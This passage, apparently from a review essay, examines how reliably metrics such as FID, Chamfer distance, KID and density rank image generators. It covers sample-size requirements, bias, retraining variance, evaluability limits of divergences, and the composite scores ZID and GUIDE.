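Vashist and colleagues conclude that the Chamfer distance ranks generators more reliably than the older metrics do. Their evidence is partly circular, because they often count a disagreement with Chamfer as an error in the other metric. They also did not compare the rankings with human judgements.

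The Chamfer distance also gives better scores to points near the centre. With a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions and 50,000 samples on each side, a perfect generator would score about 60 on both fidelity and coverage, where lower is better. A generator that always produced the mean would score about 42 on fidelity and 45 on coverage. Real embeddings have a lower effective dimension, which should make the problem milder. Even so, 10,000 images from the one-step generator iMF-XL/2 got a Chamfer-fidelity of 10.50 with Inception, slightly better than the 10.59 that Vashist and colleagues report for 10,000 real images.

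## How many samples does a trustworthy comparison need?

The number of samples a comparison needs depends on the metric, the embedding, the type of error and the gap between the generators, so no single sample size is enough for every comparison. Evaluators have to work out from the scores whether they used enough samples, by repeating the evaluation and varying the sample size. Even then, the result applies only to the trained networks that produced the samples.

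### How the gap sets the sample size

Suppose the worse generator's population value is higher by Δ, and each score has a bias of K/n. If the noise in the difference between the two scores is $s_n$ and roughly normal, then

$$P(\text{wrong order})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta+(K_{\text{worse}}-K_{\text{better}})/n}{s_n}\right),$$

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

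When Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance of their SiT generators, the noise in each FID was 0.027 at n = 50,000, so the noise in the difference between two FIDs was about 0.038. If the biases are equal and the noise falls as $1/\sqrt n$, an evaluator needs about 20,000 images per generator to rank two generators correctly 95% of the time when the gap between their FIDs is 0.1, and about 490,000 when the gap is 0.02.

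Biases are rarely equal, though. For a typical pair of the seven ImageNet generators discussed earlier, the biases differ by about 0.1 at n = 20,000, which could cancel a gap of 0.1. The type of error matters even more. In the earlier example with 2,048 coordinates, MMD needed about 300 times as many samples to detect a wrong variance as to detect a wrong mean.

### Setting up the comparison

**A trustworthy comparison uses the same n, reference set and image processing for both generators.** Equal n keeps the biases similar. A shared reference set reduces noise because its sampling errors enter both scores and partly cancel in the difference. Resizing and JPEG compression can shift FID by as much as the gains claimed for new generators, according to earlier work that Dufour and colleagues cite.

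**Scoring real data against real data at the same n gives a baseline.** Chen did this on CIFAR-10 with 200 images per set. A diffusion model's images had an FID of 130.8, while two separate sets of real images had an FID of 121.0. Subtracting the baseline does not fully correct the score, because the bias can differ between generated and real data. In another of Chen's tests, with 2,500 real embeddings per set, pulling one set 10% closer to its mean lowered FID from a baseline of 19.50 to 19.43.

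**Repeating the comparison at several values of n can reveal bias.** If the two curves cross, bias is affecting the order. *Back to Basics* (Li, 2026) chose each model's guidance setting using 8,000 images and then computed its final FID from 50,000. Stronger guidance reduces variety, so it probably lowers K. If two settings differed by 4% in K, bias would favor the less varied one by about 0.17 FID at n = 8,000 but only 0.03 at n = 50,000. Rescoring the best few settings with 50,000 images would show whether the smaller sample had led to the wrong choice.

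**Repeated draws give an estimate of the probability of a wrong order.** Berthet and colleagues could count wrong orders because they tested sets whose right order they had assumed in advance. In an ordinary comparison nobody knows the right order, so the evaluator can take the order at the largest n, check it against extrapolated scores, and count the pairs of draws that give a different order.

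Estimating the contradiction rate by counting alone takes many draws. If ten independent pairs all agree, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and it takes about 60 agreeing pairs to lower that limit to 5%. Using the mean and spread of the scores in the formula for P(wrong order) takes fewer draws but assumes roughly normal noise.

Getting the same ranking from repeated comparisons at one sample size is also not enough, because repeats don't reveal bias. In Chen's ordering test with 200 embeddings per set, FID scored a mild loss of variety as worse than a severe one in 73 of 100 pairs.

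**A comparison should report an interval for the difference between the scores.** Resampling existing images can provide one without generating more, but it adds bias. *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026) reports an FID of 5.86 from 50,000 images for a generator of bedroom photographs. Resampling those images 50 times with replacement gave an average FID of 6.14 and a 95% interval of 6.03 to 6.22, which excludes the original score. Each resample treats the original images as the whole population, which adds sampling bias a second time. The rise of 0.28 is therefore a rough estimate of the bias already in the original score.

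Two methods' intervals can also overlap even when their scores clearly differ. On photographs of churches, the same method's interval was 5.50 to 5.67, and a rival's was 5.66 to 5.77. The average scores differ by 0.12, about 2.4 times the noise in the difference.

The mean FID over several draws is a better summary than the lowest. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (Karras, 2024) reports the lowest of three FIDs for each model. On average, the lowest of three normal draws is 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.4% of the score, this lowers the reported FID by only 0.3%, but the gap grows with the number of draws, so reporting the lowest favours models that are evaluated more times.

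**A comparison should include metrics with different blind spots.** Chen altered real CIFAR-10 embeddings in four ways and measured how often each metric detected the change, with n = 200 and d = 128. A metric with no sensitivity would have a detection rate of 0.05. Density is a softer version of precision, based on how many real images' nearest-neighbour balls contain each generated image.

| Change | FID | KID | MIND | Density |
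|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Random noise added | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Mean shifted | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Two of ten classes missing | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

At this sample size, FID, KID and MIND nearly always miss both changes in spread, so their agreement adds little evidence that the spread is right. Density detects those changes but misses the absent classes.

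Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that precision and recall can both equal 1 for very different distributions, as long as the distributions cover the same range. If half the real photographs show cats and half show dogs, a generator that draws perfect cats 90% of the time and perfect dogs 10% of the time would score 1 on both. Sykes and colleagues estimate a whole curve of precision and recall values, which also reflects differences in proportions. In this example, the middle of the curve would be at 0.6, the share of the two distributions that overlaps. However, their bound on the estimation error grows exponentially with dimension.

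### One trained network or one training method?

Redrawing samples measures how reliably an evaluator has ranked two trained networks. That is enough for someone deciding which network to download, but someone choosing between training methods also needs to know whether the ranking would stay the same after retraining.

Dufour and colleagues found that retraining SiT-B/2 changed its FID more than redrawing samples did. Scoring ten sets of images from a single trained copy would therefore leave an uncertainty of about 0.44 in the method's average FID. Scoring one set from each of ten trained copies would reduce it to 0.15, with the same number of images but ten times the training.

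They also varied one source of randomness at a time. The noise that training adds at every step produced 77% of the full standard deviation, the initial weights 67%, and the order of the training images 51%. (Standard deviations don't add, so these shares can total more than 100%.) With all three fixed, only rounding differences between runs remained. The final weights still differed by 5–6%, but the standard deviation of FID was 0.047.

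Larger models and longer training did not reliably reduce the relative spread. Across four model sizes and training lengths from 200,000 to 2 million steps, the standard deviation between copies ranged from 0.74% to 2.06% of the mean FID, with a median of 1.30%.

Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive, which is too lenient when there is only one run of each method. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.8%. Two runs of the same method would then differ by more than 1.3% about half the time, and by more than 2% about a quarter of the time. They would differ by more than 3.6% only 5% of the time, which matches the stricter threshold of 3–4% given elsewhere in the paper. Averaging N runs of each method lowers the threshold to 3.6% divided by $\sqrt N$. At an FID of 15, the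 threshold is 0.54 for single runs and 0.17 for ten runs of each method.

These percentages come from one family of generators trained on ImageNet. The lowest average FID in the study of model sizes was 14.5, so applying the 1.3% figure to a generator with an FID of 2 is a guess. Tuning the guidance for each copy of SiT-B/2 lowered the relative spread to 0.67%, but it moved eight of the 25 copies by at least five places in the ranking. Evaluators should therefore compare generators under the tuning procedure they intend to use.

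The balance between training variation and sampling noise also depends on the metric. The standard deviation between copies was 3.2 times the sampling noise for FID and 4.8 times for the Fréchet distance in DINOv2. The ratio was 1.1 for precision, 1.4 for density and only 0.28 for recall. Recall draws its nearest-neighbour balls around generated images, so every new set of images changes the balls as well as the points.

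*Jet Image Generation in High Energy Physics Using Diffusion Models* (2025) compares two generators by training each one ten times with different seeds. It then compares their average scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different spreads. Few teams have enough compute to do this for large image generators. Dufour and colleagues' experiments took about 100,000 GPU-hours.

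### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose an evaluator compares two ImageNet generators, G and H, using FID on Inception embeddings. At each sample size n, the evaluator draws ten sets of n images from each generator and scores every set against the same stored reference statistics. Comparing every set from G with every set from H gives 100 pairs. The numbers here are invented, but the biases and noise are similar to those of real generators.

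| n | G, mean ± noise | H, mean ± noise | Pairs in which H scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.70 ± 0.03 | 8.85 ± 0.03 | 0 of 100 |
| 20,000 | 4.05 ± 0.016 | 4.05 ± 0.016 | 50 of 100 |
| 50,000 | 3.12 ± 0.01 | 3.09 ± 0.01 | 98 of 100 |

G scores better in every pair at n = 5,000, but the curves cross at n = 20,000, so G's early lead came from a smaller bias. An evaluator who stopped at n = 5,000 would report a clear win for G.

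Extrapolating from the two larger sample sizes to unlimited samples puts H ahead by 0.05, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.07. The evaluator leaves out the smallest sample size because it is too close to d = 2,048 for a straight line to be reliable. At n = 50,000, the order is reversed in two of the 100 pairs. The pairs share draws, so this count gives only a rough estimate of the reversal rate, but the formula gives a similar rate of 1.7%.

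Suppose the evaluator decided in advance to call the generators "ranked" if the order at the largest n matches the extrapolated order and the estimated wrong-order rate is below 5%. These two networks are then "ranked", with H better by FID. With only the results at n = 20,000, the verdict would have been "not resolved".

The comparison between the two training methods is also **not resolved**. If retraining changes each FID by 1.3%, or about 0.04, two runs of the same method would differ by 0.05 or more nearly 40% of the time. The evaluator would need about ten training runs of each method to have an 80% chance of confirming a true gap of 0.05.

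### Which metrics can finite samples settle?

More samples eventually separated G from H, but with some metrics no fixed sample size guarantees this. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) consider an evaluator who knows the exact probabilities under two models and has m real samples. A metric is **strongly evaluable** if, for any chosen tolerance and failure rate, some m lets the evaluator pick a model whose score is worse than the other's by no more than the tolerance. The same m must work for every pair of models and every distribution of real data. A metric is **weakly evaluable** if the chosen model's score is at most a fixed multiple of the other's, plus the tolerance.

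| Metric | Guarantee from finite samples |
|---|---|
| Difference in the average of one bounded test | Strongly evaluable |
| Largest such difference over a limited class of tests | Strongly evaluable |
| Total variation distance | Weakly evaluable, up to a factor of 3 |
| KL and Rényi divergences | Not even weakly evaluable |

A test here is any function that assigns a number to a sample, such as 1 if a generated program is correct and 0 if not. For a bounded test, halving the error tolerance takes about four times as many samples, whatever the dimension of the data. When a metric takes the largest difference over many yes-or-no tests, the same fourfold rule holds if the class of tests has finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many points its tests can label in every possible way.

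The total variation distance allows every yes-or-no test, so it has no such limit. The best possible guarantee is then that the chosen model is at most 3 times as far from the true distribution as the closest candidate, so an evaluator might choose a model at a distance of 0.3 over one at 0.1. Even that guarantee assumes the evaluator knows the models' probabilities, which can't be read off from generated samples alone.

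A strongly evaluable metric can still need an impractically large sample. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no list of sample-size formulas covers every metric of this kind that samples can estimate. For any formula on the list, some such metric needs more samples than it gives.

**Rényi divergences** fail because events too rare to appear in the sample can decide their values. For a real distribution Q, a model P and an order α > 1, the divergence is

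$$D_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x Q(x)^\alpha P(x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Aiyer and colleagues' proof uses two models that differ only on two rare outcomes. With numbers filled in, the models could be:

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Rare outcome a | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Rare outcome b | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-20}$ |

If the real data follow Model 1, its divergence is 0. For α = 2, outcome b contributes $(10^{-6})^2/10^{-20}=10^8$ to Model 2's sum, so Model 2's divergence is about 18.4. If the real data follow Model 2, the scores are swapped. But about 95% of the time, 50,000 real samples will contain only the common outcome, and the evaluator will have no basis for choosing between the models. A hundred million samples would be enough for this pair, but a pair with even rarer outcomes would need even more. Total variation distance is hardly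 affected by this problem, because the distance between the two models is about one in a million.

The KL divergence fails for the same reason, but only in more extreme cases, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Here the divergence is only about 0.00003. For it to reach 10, the smaller probability would have to be around $e^{-10{,}000{,}000}$.

The coverage profile ignores the size of extreme ratios, but that does not solve the problem either. It measures the share of real data to which the model gives at most 1/N of the true probability. Suppose N = 2 and an outcome has a true probability of 0.9. A model that gives it 0.45 is exactly at the threshold, so its score is 0.9. If the true probability were 0.8999, the ratio would be just under 2 and the score would drop to 0. A modest sample could not distinguish the two cases.

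These are worst-case results, and evaluators can often do better with ordinary models. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) gives confidence intervals for the difference between two models' KL divergences. The difference is easier to estimate than either divergence, because the unknown density of the real data cancels:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_2)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log P_2(x)-\log P_1(x)\right].$$

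In 1,000 repeated experiments, these intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should, but intervals from resampling separate nearest-neighbour estimates of each divergence did not. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which allows models that assign arbitrarily extreme probabilities to events that never appear in the sample.

### What combined scores add and hide

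Combining several metrics in one score can cover more types of error, but the way they are combined decides how much each error counts. Chen's ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic) is the combined test described earlier, with six components from two Gaussian kernels and a neighbour graph. It divides each component's deviation by its noise and converts the result to a tail probability. With these probabilities sorted from smallest, $r_{(1)}$, to largest, $r_{(6)}$, the score is

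$$S=-\log\left(\min_i\frac{6\,r_{(i)}}{i}\right),$$

or 0 if the minimum is above 1. If one component is five standard deviations from its expected value and the others are at theirs, S is 12.6. If all six are five standard deviations away, S is 14.4. One strong deviation therefore nearly determines the score, and components cannot cancel each other.

Chen tested this on eight types of error, with n = 200 and d = 128. ZID detected each type at least 70% of the time, while each of the 12 outside metrics had a detection rate of 8% or lower on at least one type. When ZID's components agree on the direction, it also shows whether generated samples vary too much or too little. But for four of the eight types, a specialised or standard metric was more sensitive. Chen also chose the types and strengths of error, so ZID's advantage may be smaller on the errors that real generators make.

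ZID has no explicit weights, but dividing by noise gives more weight to errors that are easier to detect. A harmless but consistent difference could therefore outweigh a serious one that is hard to measure, and their relative weight can change with n. The choice of components also affects how much each error counts. Removing the graph lowered the average detection rate from 82% to 49%. Removing the narrower kernel left the average at 82%, but lowered the rate for nonlinear dependence between coordinates from 98% to 86% and slightly raised it for some other errors.

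Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, propose a ranking called GUIDE that avoids adding scores together. It uses four measures:

- **Quality:** how well a classifier trained only on generated samples performs on real ones.
- **Utility:** how much adding generated samples to real training data helps, compared with adding the same number of real samples.
- **Indistinguishability:** how hard it is for a classifier to tell generated samples from real ones.
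- **Similarity:** how thoroughly the two kinds of sample mix among nearest neighbours.

GUIDE first groups generators by how many of four minimum standards they fail. Within each group, it repeatedly simulates scores based on how much they vary between evaluation runs. One generator dominates another when it is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. The generator that dominates others most often ranks first.

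Keeping the measures separate can reveal problems that distances between distributions miss. On CIFAR-10, a small StyleGAN2 ranked third by both FID and KID, but its Utility was 0. In a controlled test, replacing generated samples with copies of training data raised Similarity and lowered Utility.

Dominance needs no numerical weights, but it still depends on the evaluator's choices. Counting failed standards treats every failure as equally serious, and the result depends on where the evaluator sets the thresholds and which classifier they use. In the controlled tests, half the runs failed the Utility standard with one simple classifier and none failed with another.

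Dominance also leaves many pairs undecided. If two generators are equally good and their four scores vary independently, one dominates the other in only one simulation in eight. Their ranking may depend on how often each dominates other generators in the group, so adding a third generator could reverse their order. Simionescu and Costa warn that the dominance counts do not give the probability that a ranking is right and do not include variation from retraining.
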